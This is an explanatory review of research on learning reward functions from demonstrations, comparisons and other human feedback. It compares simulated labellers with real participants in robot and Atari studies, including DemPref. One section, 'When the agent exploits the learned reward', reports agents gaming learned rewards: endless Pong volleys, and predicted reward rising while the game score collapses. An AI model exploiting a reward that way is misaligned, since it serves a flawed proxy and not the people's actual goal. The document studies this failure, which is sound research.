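# Simulated humans and real participants in tests of reward learning from several kinds of feedback

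## How simulated humans are built and what a user study adds

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer what a person wants from their feedback. They produce a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to behaviour the person likes better. A planner or training algorithm then searches for behaviour that scores well. Engineers use these methods when they cannot write a good reward function by hand, as is the case for most tasks other than games with a built-in score. Many systems now combine several kinds of feedback. Researchers have tested most of these systems on programs that simulate people, but these tests do not establish how far the results carry over to real people.

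In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table. The arm should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person sitting nearby. The mug's tilt and the arm's distances from the table, the laptop and the person are called features. The reward of a movement, or trajectory, is a weighted sum of its features. The weights express trade-offs, such as how long a detour is worth making to avoid the laptop. The robot can measure the features but must learn the weights from feedback.

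### What each kind of feedback conveys

The person at the table can teach the arm with several types of feedback. They can guide it by hand through the whole task (a demonstration), watch two movements and pick the better one (a comparison), push the arm away from the laptop while it moves (a correction), score a finished movement from 1 to 10 (a rating), or hit the off switch (a stop).

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common way to interpret all of these kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, many of which the person is never shown. To interpret the feedback, the designer lists the options and maps each one to something the robot could do. This is trivial for a comparison, which has two options, both on the screen. The learner infers that the chosen movement has at least as much reward as the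 other. For a demonstration, the options are all the movements the person could have shown, so the learner infers from a single demonstration that the chosen movement has at least as much reward as any of the others. A correction is a choice among possible pushes, and each push maps to the planned path, bent smoothly so that it passes through the new point. A stop is a choice between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Pressing it maps to the path so far followed by standing still, so the learner infers that standing still is better than continuing.

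Their example is a small grid world with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, the person's choice can show that walking on the rug is bad, but it gives no information about how much the goal matters. A demonstration does give that information, because many of the routes the person didn't choose never reach the goal.

Ratings are harder to fit into this scheme. Jeon and colleagues cover only praise and punishment. They cite evidence that people give these relative to what they expected the robot to do, so they read a punishment as "worse than the movement I had in mind". Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, take a 1-to-10 score more literally, as a number that the learned reward should reproduce, so the same score from the same person means different things under the two readings.

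People also make mistakes, so the learner needs a model of how reliably they choose. Nearly all of this work uses the noisy-choice model, also known as the Boltzmann model. For two options A and B with rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that the person picks A is

P(A) = exp(β · R(A)) / [exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B))]

where β, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly the choice follows the reward. Suppose A is better by 1. At β = 1 the person picks it with probability 0.73, and at β = 0.1 with probability 0.52, barely better than a coin. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person never errs. With more than two options the denominator simply sums over all of them. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea of a person who settles for good enough: if all one knows is how far the person's average choice falls short of the best, this is the distribution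 that assumes nothing else, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. The value has no meaning apart from the units of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

The formula can also be used for fusion, which means learning one reward from two or more types of feedback. The learner multiplies the probabilities of all the pieces of feedback, using a separate β for each type, and favours the rewards that make the full set most likely. This assumes that the pieces are independent given the reward and that the same reward produced all of them. A program that generates all its feedback from one reward always meets the second assumption, but a person may not.

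### Building a simulated human

A simulated human is a program that generates feedback from a reward function it has been given. Other names for it are oracle, synthetic teacher and scripted teacher. The program uses the noisy-choice formula to generate choices from a reward, while the learner uses the same formula to infer a reward from choices.

To build a simulated human, researchers first choose a true reward, the function that the feedback is meant to convey and against which they score the learned reward. In standard benchmarks, this is the task's built-in score, such as how well a simulated robot walks. In robot studies, it is often a list of weights, and researchers may sample many lists to imitate people with different tastes. For *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 random lists, grouped them into clusters and used the cluster centres as ten simulated users.

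To simulate demonstrations, Metz and colleagues train expert policies on the true reward by reinforcement learning and record what the best of them do from saved starting points. For corrections, they have one of these experts take over from the first state of a mediocre stretch of behaviour, and keep the new version only if it earns more true reward. For ratings, they add up the reward in each clip, giving later steps less weight, divide the range of totals into ten equal bands and use the band number as the score.

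Comparisons are the simplest feedback to simulate. The program adds up the true reward in each of two clips and picks the clip with the larger total. Metz and colleagues discard pairs whose totals are very close, which removes the hardest comparisons.

The last step in building a simulated human is to add errors to its feedback, which is perfect up to this point. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a widely used recipe for doing this with comparisons. Its program first skips the question if neither clip contains enough reward to be worth judging, then declares a tie if the totals are nearly equal. Otherwise it draws an answer from the noisy-choice formula and flips that answer with a fixed probability, 10% in the paper's tests. Another setting makes the simulated human short-sighted by discounting earlier steps of each clip by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the first step of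 a 50-step clip would count for about 0.6% as much as the last.

The flip is equally likely whether the two options differ a lot or a little, whereas errors under the noisy-choice formula are most common when the options are nearly equal. At β = 1, the formula produces a 10% error rate for pairs that differ by about 2.2 units of reward, with a higher rate for closer pairs and a rate close to zero for distant ones. Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms with one flaw switched on at a time. Both coped fairly well with skipped questions and ties, which even helped on a hard walking task. Wrong answers, from flips or from β = 1, often hurt both algorithms badly.

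Feedback other than comparisons needs its own kinds of noise. Metz and colleagues add random noise to ratings, and for demonstrations they add it to the recorded states and actions. A single number sets the amount of noise for all feedback types, which keeps the experiment simple. But the simulation cannot show whether a person whose ratings are 20% noisy also gives demonstrations that are 20% noisy, and Metz and colleagues call for studies with human subjects to find suitable values.

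### Why researchers simulate, and what they leave out

The most obvious reason to use simulated humans is that collecting answers from real people takes a long time. Metz and colleagues train on datasets of 10,000 clips. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, a robot-customisation study by Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), people took 27 seconds on average to pick a favourite from three options. At that pace, 10,000 answers would take 75 hours, for one dataset in one environment. A simulated human also gives the same answers under the same settings, so different research groups can test algorithms under identical conditions. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function, but with a simulated human they can measure exactly how much true reward the trained system earns.

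Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, accept all this but still think simulation is not enough by itself. Real labellers tire, misread the task, get distracted, answer late and disagree with each other. In one set of language tasks they cite, the researchers themselves agreed with each other on only about 60% of a sample. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, make the more basic complaint that models of people as noisily rational and unbiased are too simple, because how someone gives feedback depends on who they are and on the context, and changes over time.

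Feedback can contain three kinds of error. Random noise scatters around the true reward and averages out with more data. An injected bias is a directional error that researchers write into a simulated human, such as the short-sightedness in B-Pref. Merker and colleagues give their simulated demonstrator a separate β for every feature, and setting one of these to zero makes it ignore that feature, such as the distance to the person, in every demonstration. A systematic gap is a stable difference between what a feedback type conveys and what a real person wants. Someone who cannot twist the arm far enough to keep the mug level will demonstrate a tilt they do not want, and more demonstrations will only increase the learner's confidence in that tilt. Injected biases can resemble systematic gaps, but researchers choose their size and direction and can design the learner to account for them. The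 size of a systematic gap has to be measured in people.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that if the noisy-choice model cannot explain what people do even when the reward is known, a learner that relies on the model cannot recover the correct reward from their behaviour. Testing whether the model can explain behaviour requires participants whose reward is known, which researchers usually ensure by assigning them one.

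### Two kinds of user study

In a study with an assigned reward, the experimenter gives participants a goal and scores their feedback against it. CRED is an example, though it learns only from comparisons and doesn't combine several kinds of feedback. To choose which pairs of movements to show, it samples several guesses at the person's reward weights, plans the best movement for each guess, and rearranges the scene until some pair of movements would be especially informative. Tung and colleagues tested it with 25 participants, who answered six questions per task. For a delivery robot, they told participants to prefer routes that avoid asphalt roads, and said the robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so.

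Those instructions defined the correct answer and were based on a list of weights that participants never saw. Before rescaling, the weights were −5 for distance on asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for path length, and −0.1 each for paved ground and concrete. A participant who took the remark about energy lightly and was happy to send the robot over the grass would have interpreted the instructions reasonably but still lowered the score.

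CRED's learned rewards had a median correlation of 0.78 with the assigned ones in this navigation task, and 0.97 in a tabletop task where the arm had to avoid passing over electronics. The next-best method, which shows random movements in randomly altered scenes, reached 0.57 and 0.75. In simulation, that method had kept up with CRED in navigation but fallen behind on the tabletop. With real participants, CRED was clearly ahead in navigation, but its lead in accuracy on the tabletop was not statistically significant, despite the wide gap between the medians. Tung and colleagues attribute the navigation result to movements that people found hard to interpret, since the random routes need not reach the goal. A simulated human can total the reward of such a route as easily as any other. The researchers suggest that some participants may not have followed the instructions, which would explain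 the outliers on the tabletop. This is hard to confirm from the answers alone, because a participant who misunderstood the goal is hard to tell apart from one whose answers the learner misinterpreted.

In an own-preference study, participants act on their own preferences instead of ones assigned by the experimenters. Dennler and colleagues asked 42 people to rank videos, sounds and head movements that a small household robot could use as signals, partly to avoid having to "engineer" responses by telling people what to prefer. Because they had no known true preferences to compare against, the researchers trained a model on 70% of each person's rankings and checked how well it predicted the rest. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), 60 people judged a simulated feeding robot over five meals. Participants preferred the personalised robot at every meal after the first, and its choices increasingly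 matched the sauce, ready signal and amount of talking they said they wanted.

Assigning participants a reward shows whether they can communicate a known goal through a given interface, and how much true reward is lost when they fail. It reveals little about whether they would have wanted the learned behaviour for themselves. A study of participants' own preferences can reveal when a robot has learned faithfully from someone's feedback but the person dislikes the result. To find this out, researchers have to ask the person in a different way, because predicting held-out rankings from earlier ones will not expose an error that runs through all the rankings.

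### Three checks

Judging a claim that one mix of feedback beats another requires knowing which conditions the researchers compared in simulation. Jeon and colleagues, for example, report that demonstrations work best early and comparisons work best later, for fine-tuning. They tested this on 50 simulated true rewards, with feedback that contained no errors. With these error-free teachers, the mixture ended with lower performance regret (the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward) than demonstrations alone, and it got there in fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

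The next thing to check is which comparison a study ran with people, since it is often smaller than the one run in simulation. Tung and colleagues used ablations, tests that remove one component to see what it contributed, to show that both halves of CRED matter, but they ran these only on simulated users. To spare participants fatigue, they included only three methods in the user study. Merker and colleagues study comparisons that repair flawed demonstrations, but their 12 participants only answered comparisons. The experimenters fixed in advance which feature the demonstrations neglected and gave the system that information. The results with people also differed from those in simulation. Telling the simulated human which feature to attend to made a standard learner level off below its usual accuracy, because the simulated human then ignored everything else. With people, who had ten questions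 per task, such explanations raised accuracy on average across the standard and improved learners. Some participants said they wanted to keep balancing the features, which the simulated human could not do after being told which one to attend to.

The last check is whether the budgets were equal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows with an ideal simulated teacher that the ranking of feedback types can change with the budget alone. With five items of each type, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards most, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed them down most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. Simulated users and real participants should also get the same budget. In navigation, CRED's simulated users needed around 16 questions, but its participants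 got six.

The same number of labels can take different amounts of effort to give. For this reason, Kaufmann and colleagues object to comparing methods by number of labels and recommend measuring people's time as well. Merker and colleagues compared their participants, who answered comparisons, with an earlier group who had physically guided the arm. The average score for physical demand was 3.8 for answering comparisons and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload differed much less (17.4 against 24.2), and with 12 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

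## Atari games learned from demonstrations and comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the score. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The team used the noisy-choice formula to fit a neural network, the reward model, to these comparisons, and trained the agents on its output. They also ran the system with an error-free simulated human. These agents learned from comparisons alone; the 2018 study built directly on this work by adding demonstrations, and found some of the same differences between real and simulated humans.

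### Comparisons alone

On the robot tasks, 700 human answers were as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers did significantly better than synthetic ones. Contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this apparently guided learning better than the bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward.

In the seven Atari games, training on 5,500 human comparisons usually worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues give three possible reasons for the shortfall: contractors made mistakes, different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently, and they worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations. The researchers did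 not test these explanations separately.

The worst case was Q\*bert, a game about hopping across a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. With human labels the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better with human labels than with synthetic ones, and even better than the same training algorithm given the true score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely gets any reward to learn from. People tended to reward any progress towards passing. Giving credit for steps towards a goal before the agent reaches it is known as reward shaping.

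Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average three runs for Atari and five for the robot tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Adding demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) wanted to fix two weaknesses of learning rewards from people's comparisons of clips. An agent that explores at random produces clips with little variety, so comparing them provides little information. Comparisons are also a slow way to communicate, at a few hundred bits of information per hour by the researchers' estimate.

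Training starts from an expert's recorded games. The agent learns to copy the expert's actions and then plays on its own, and a labeller compares pairs of 1.7-second clips from that play. A reward model learns from these comparisons. The agent then trains against the reward model for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, while the labeller keeps comparing clips of its latest play. The expert's games stay in the agent's training data throughout, and an extra loss term pushes the agent to value the expert's actions above the alternatives.

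In this basic version, the demonstrations shape only the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the reward model learns only from comparisons. A second version, the only one that is strictly speaking fusion, also feeds the demonstrations to the reward model. It pairs each clip from the agent's first attempts with a random clip of the expert and automatically labels the expert's clip as better. With the largest budget, the 500 initial comparisons yield 1,000 of these automatic labels, which require no human time.

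Ibarz and colleagues ran experiments on nine Atari games. Six came from the earlier work, and they added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent exploring without help makes little progress in them. In every condition, the demonstrations came from a real person, an expert game tester who recorded between three and nine episodes per game. The comparisons mostly came from a simulated human.

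| Setup | Demonstrations | Who compared the clips | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | yes | nobody | none |
| Comparisons only | no | simulated human | 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 |
| Demonstrations and comparisons | yes | simulated human | 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 |
| The same, plus automatic labels | yes, also for the reward model | simulated human | 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 |
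| Demonstrations and comparisons | yes | contractors | 6,800 or 3,400 |

The first two rows are ablations. Adding synthetic comparisons to imitation improved the score in every game except Private Eye, according to the paper's game-by-game account, though its abstract gives the figure as seven games out of nine. In six games, the score improved even with the fewest comparisons. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the automatic labels were also used.

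Removing the demonstrations greatly reduced performance in four games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. In Enduro the demonstrations reduced performance, because the expert was relatively poor at the game and the agent had to learn to play better than the expert. The automatic labels helped in the three games that are hard to explore. They hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy of tunneling through the bricks and bouncing the ball behind the wall.

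Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The expert's demonstrations total 12 to 84 minutes per game, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at 750 an hour. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper asked whether those hours would be better spent on more demonstrations. The paper gives a partial answer. Runs with half the demonstrations scored similarly, so the benefit of adding more seems to run out quickly. But those runs also used comparisons, and none used nine hours of demonstrations.

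### Contractors in place of the program

The human-labelled runs used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Their labels led to better results than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, a shooting game. Results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about the same in the other five games. Again, there was one human-labelled run at the full budget, compared with three synthetic ones. The program labelled new clips after every round, while the contractors did so about every six hours, or roughly every 12 rounds.

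The experiments with human labels showed that an agent that starts from demonstrations can keep learning from real people's comparisons, in most games about as well as from a program's. But the tests of what the demonstrations contribute used only a program's comparisons, because no contractor labelled clips for an agent trained without demonstrations. The findings that demonstrations halve the human time needed and rescue performance in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye therefore rest on synthetic comparisons. The version with automatic labels was also never tested with human comparisons.

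Human labels failed in Q\*bert in 2017, and a year later, with demonstrations, they did about as well as synthetic ones. This improvement doesn't show how much the demonstrations helped, because Ibarz and colleagues had also switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and that alone changed the scores a great deal. With synthetic comparisons and no demonstrations, the switch lowered the score from 10,000 to 3,000 in Beamrider and raised it from 0 to 1,600 in Enduro.

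Another reviewer doubted that a program able to tell 23 points from 24 is a reasonable substitute for a person. The Q\*bert results support this doubt on short timescales, where the reward model trained on human feedback did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but the model trained on synthetic feedback did. Over 1,000 steps the difference hardly mattered, and both models tracked the score well.

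Whether human or synthetic labels work better in Breakout can depend heavily on the rest of the system. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) compared crowdsourced and synthetic labels for agents that learned from recorded play, with 2,000 comparisons per game. In Breakout, the crowd's labels led to a score of 33.5 and the synthetic ones to 3.0, the reverse of the 2018 result. In Boxing and Enduro, the crowd's lead was well within the spread between runs. The researchers hypothesize that people notice details the score leaves out.

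### Do random mistakes explain the loss?

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that the contractors gave wrong answers 5 to 10% of the time, or 340 to 680 times in 6,800 answers. They then made the simulated human give wrong answers at various rates, in the same setup the contractors used. If careless mistakes alone explained the lower scores with human feedback, simulated feedback with the same error rate should lead to similarly low scores.

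Random labelling errors at rates of 5 to 10% made little difference except in Montezuma's Revenge, where they did significant harm. They therefore explain part of the poor human result in that game, but little of the losses in Breakout and Pong. The learner handles random errors best at a rate of about 5%, because its formula assumes that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time and so gets 5% of even the easiest comparisons wrong.

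The better explanation for Breakout and Pong is that the contractors' priorities differed somewhat from the game's score. They put hitting the ball ahead of scoring points, so under the learned reward it was sometimes worth missing the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The guide that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors may show where this priority came from, since for Breakout it lists hitting the ball first and breaking blocks second. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalize death, and the agent became passive.

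These errors create a systematic gap because a few hundred answers that consistently favour an easy hit teach the reward model to value easy hits. The case is less clear in Pong, where the agent improved significantly with more human labels. More labels shouldn't shrink a purely systematic gap, so the smaller label budget probably also limited the agent's performance. Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they counted mistakes. If they counted every answer that contradicted the score, the 5 to 10% includes deliberate answers, and the rate of accidental errors was lower.

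Other Atari results also suggest that an error rate alone predicts little. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) learned rewards from 12 ranked demonstrations per game. They compared rankings by true score with rankings by the majority vote of six online workers per pair. In Beam Rider, the majority was right on only 63% of the pairs it decided, yet the agent scored 3,457, slightly above the 3,336 it got from the true ranking. In Pong, the majority was right on 80%, but the score fell from −2 with the true ranking to −13. In Enduro, the majority was right on 59% and the agent learned nothing, whereas it scored 587 with the true ranking. The researchers also added errors on a simulated hopping robot by swapping neighbours in the ranking, and their method still worked with about 15% of pairs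 wrong. That figure would have predicted failure in Beam Rider, where 37% of the decided pairs were wrong, and only mild trouble in Pong, where 20% were.

The workers in that study ranked demonstrations that a trained program had produced. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues used demonstrations by novice human players but ranked them by the true score. They never combined human demonstrations with human rankings.

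Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated teachers to test whether it matters which comparisons are wrong. They held the share of wrong answers fixed, at levels between 10 and 40%, and varied which comparisons were wrong. In some settings, a method that filters out suspicious labels did much worse when errors were tied to features of the clips than when labels were flipped uniformly at random. But on a walking robot, errors tied to how hard the robot drove its joints did less damage than uniform ones. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels on two robot-hand datasets contradict the true reward in 55% and 60% of pairs, more than the 50% expected from random labels.

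### When the agent exploits the learned reward

A learned reward can also fail when every label is correct. In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the synthetic comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

Ibarz and colleagues tested for this problem by freezing the reward model from their most successful synthetic run in each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour to which the model wrongly assigned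 high reward. During normal training such errors are usually corrected, since the labeller sees clips of the bad behaviour and marks them down. Even then, performance sometimes dropped for a while, especially with noisy labels.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, followed this up with synthetic labels on a simulated running robot. Training the original agent for longer between rounds of labelling made it run better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model did worse. Their explanation is that a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with.

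Human labels caused a problem of their own in the 2018 experiments. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. People had similarly rewarded progress in Enduro a year earlier, and it had helped, but this time the agent got stuck in what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", repeating fruitless behaviour that the learned reward favoured.

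## DemPref: one demonstration followed by comparison questions

Labellers for the Atari agents compared thousands of clips, but someone teaching a physical robot arm usually has time for only a few dozen comparisons, each providing at most one bit of information. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, proposed DemPref for this setting. The person first gives one or more demonstrations, which are informative but imprecise. The robot then asks comparison questions to resolve what the demonstrations left unclear. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, added a better way to choose the questions and a proof that demonstrations should come first.

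### How the method works

As in the coffee-carrying example, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot has to learn the weights. For the Fetch robot, which has an arm with seven joints, the features are the gripper's average distance to a target, its average height above the table and its average distance from a box. DemPref keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible list of weights. At first all lists are equally likely. A demonstration with feature totals Φ changes the belief to

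b(w) ∝ exp(β_D · w · Φ)

where w is a list of weights, β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations, and ∝ means "proportional to". Weights that give the demonstration a high reward become more likely. After each comparison, the robot multiplies the belief by the probability of the person's answer under the noisy-choice formula. Most of the experiments set β_D to 0.02 and the coefficient for comparisons to 1, so the robot trusts a demonstration much less than a comparison for the same difference in reward.

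This update leaves out the denominator of the noisy-choice formula, which is a sum over all the movements the person could have shown and depends on the weights. Without it, the update favours weights proportional to the demonstration's feature totals. If those totals are 8 for one feature and 2 for another, it favours weights in the ratio 4 to 1, whatever trade-off the person had in mind. The comparison questions then have to correct the error.

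The original version of DemPref chooses questions by volume removal. For each candidate pair of movements, the robot calculates how much of its belief each answer would rule out. It then shows the pair whose less useful answer would rule out the most.

### Results with simulated users

Palan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: driving on a highway (Driver), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and reaching with the Fetch arm. They set the true weights for each task by hand. A planner produced the demonstrations by searching for the movement with the highest true reward, and a simulated human answered the questions according to the noisy-choice formula. They scored the method by alignment, the average cosine similarity between the true weights and the weights in the robot's belief, where 1 is a perfect match.

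After one demonstration and 10 questions, the robot reached the same alignment that took 30 questions without a demonstration in Driver, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 on Fetch. The demonstration saved 10 to 25 questions. Each condition ran eight times. The paper describes runs of 25 questions and doesn't explain the figures of 30 and 35.

More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one in Lunar Lander, but in Driver they were better only during the first 10 questions. On Fetch, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on Fetch, and that several poor ones concentrate the belief in the wrong place. However, a planner produced these demonstrations, so no human error was involved. The simplified update could also be the cause, because it can pull the belief away from the true weights even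 when the demonstrations are perfect, and each further demonstration strengthens the pull. The experiment did not separate the two explanations.

Palan and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the demonstration on the screen as a third option. The person ranks all three movements, and the favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. To test how much the demonstration's quality matters, they generated 100 demonstrations and used the worst and the best. Starting from the worst, 10 of these questions were worth about 20 ordinary ones in Lunar Lander and far more than 25 in Driver. Starting from the best, they were worth about 15 in Lunar Lander and 20 in Driver. The variant helped most when the demonstration was poor, but the researchers left it out of their study with people.

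### Fifteen people and a physical arm

For that study, Palan and colleagues recruited 15 people, six of whom had some experience in robotics. They asked participants to bring the gripper as close as possible to the target without hitting the box, and to keep it low. Participants gave demonstrations by steering the gripper with a keyboard. Each participant trained the robot in two ways, in varying order. One system learned from five demonstrations alone, and DemPref learned from one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers then trained a controller in simulation on each learned reward and ran it three times on the real arm, in a different scene from the one used for teaching.

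Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred DemPref for training a robot on a similar task (p = 0.0201 for both). They did not rate it as easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about the wait for each comparison question, which was about 45 seconds and added up to more than 11 minutes. One found the comparison questions hard to understand.

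The simulation had not predicted this preference. Palan and colleagues had chosen the amounts of feedback, five demonstrations or one demonstration plus 15 questions, so that a simulated user would get about equally close to the true weights with either. The two systems may have come out unequal with real people for several reasons.

The most obvious explanation is that participants steered the robot poorly. The simulated demonstrator was a planner that controlled the arm directly, whereas participants wrote comments such as "I had a hard time controlling the robot". Bad demonstrations would hurt the system that learned only from demonstrations more.

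The demonstrations-only system also overfitted to the training scene. In many cases the arm did not try to reach the target. Palan and colleagues found that several of the learned rewards put too much weight on avoiding the box. In one of the two test scenes the box was closer to the robot than it had been during teaching, so the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the target. They expect that better features and more varied training scenes would fix the problem. If so, part of DemPref's advantage comes from testing in a new scene after teaching in only one.

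The two evaluations also measured different things. Alignment compares the learned weights with the true ones, while participants judged what the arm did, and rewards with the same alignment can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose the true weights are 2 for reaching the target, 1 for avoiding the box and 1 for staying low. A learned reward that ignores height (2, 1, 0) and one that exaggerates the box (2, 2.5, 1) both have an alignment of 0.91. The arm could reach the target from too high up under the first reward, and never approach a target near the box under the second.

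The excessive weight on the box has the most direct support, because the researchers found it in the learned rewards. But it could result from poor steering, if people who did not trust their control of the arm kept well away from the box. The study had no condition that would separate these causes, such as demonstrations by skilled operators or a test in the original scene.

The study gives a good reason to replace four of five demonstrations with 15 questions. It doesn't show whether to keep the remaining demonstration, because no participant taught the robot with questions alone. Only the tests with simulated users measured whether adding a demonstration improves on questions alone, and the saving of 10 to 25 questions in those tests depends on demonstrations from a planner. With a demonstration as poor as the participants' comments suggest, the saving could be smaller, or the demonstration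 could even slow learning.

### Questions that people can answer

Some of the trouble with the questions comes from volume removal itself. If the two options in a question are identical, each answer has a probability of one half under every list of weights. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question can score higher, although the answer would teach the robot nothing. In practice, the search usually stops at a local optimum, a question that scores lower but is more useful. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) attributes the method's success to these local optima.

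Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain:

information gain = H(answer | belief) − average over w of H(answer | w)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. It is large when the options are too similar for the person to choose reliably, such as merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. For two identical movements, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half of the robot's belief is on weights that firmly favour one movement and half is on weights that firmly favour the other, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that a choice between two options can provide. Volume removal gives these two questions the same score.

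Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks, with 100 random true rewards per task. On all four, learning was faster when questions were chosen by information gain than by volume removal. The simulated humans also gave fewer wrong answers to the information-gain questions, as expected, since the noisy-choice formula produces most errors when the options are close. A separate test was needed to show whether people would find these questions easier.

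Fifteen people answered questions in Driver and in Tosser, a simulation of a robot that throws an object into baskets, and 12 answered questions about the physical Fetch arm. They first ranked the features in plain language, to help them stay consistent, and then answered according to their own preferences. In each task they answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart among these questions, a significant difference in Driver and Tosser.

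At the end, participants in Driver and Tosser watched the best movement under each of the two learned rewards and preferred the movement from the information-gain reward (p < 0.05 in both tasks). The researchers skipped this step on Fetch because planning the movements would have taken too long. The simulated prediction about ease therefore held with people, as did the advantage in final behaviour in the two tasks where it was measured. Learning speed can't be checked this way because the participants' true weights are unknown.

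Bıyık and colleagues cite later research which found that easy questions can mislead people into thinking the robot has not understood what it has already learned. The study that compared DemPref with five demonstrations used volume removal. They report that study again but did not repeat it with information gain, so the finding that DemPref was no easier to use may not apply to the newer version.

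Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer gives each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when every remaining question's penalty exceeds its expected information gain. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the best stopping point in expectation. They tested the rule only on simulated users, with a penalty that favours questions whose options differ mainly in one feature. They did not base the penalty on people's time or effort.

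### The proof that demonstrations should come first

The theorem states that if people demonstrate according to the noisy-choice model, asking information-gain questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information about the weights as asking them before. A demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives, because the robot has no influence on it. The robot does choose the questions, and it can choose better ones if it already has the demonstration. In symbols, with I for information about the weights w and D for the demonstrations,

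I(w; D) + I(w; answers to questions chosen with D | D) ≥ I(w; D) + I(w; answers to questions chosen without D | D)

For a single question this is certain, since the best question given the demonstration can't be worse than one chosen without it. It is less certain for a series, because the robot picks each question for its immediate value without planning ahead, which could in principle lead to a worse series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this method has no performance guarantee when the robot uses information gain.

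The theorem also measures information under the model's assumptions, so a demonstration counts as informative even if bad steering makes it misleading and concentrates the belief around the wrong weights. The robot then chooses its questions based on that belief. The proof further assumes that people would give the same demonstration before and after the questions, but someone who has just watched 30 robot movements in 15 questions may have a better idea of what the arm can do.

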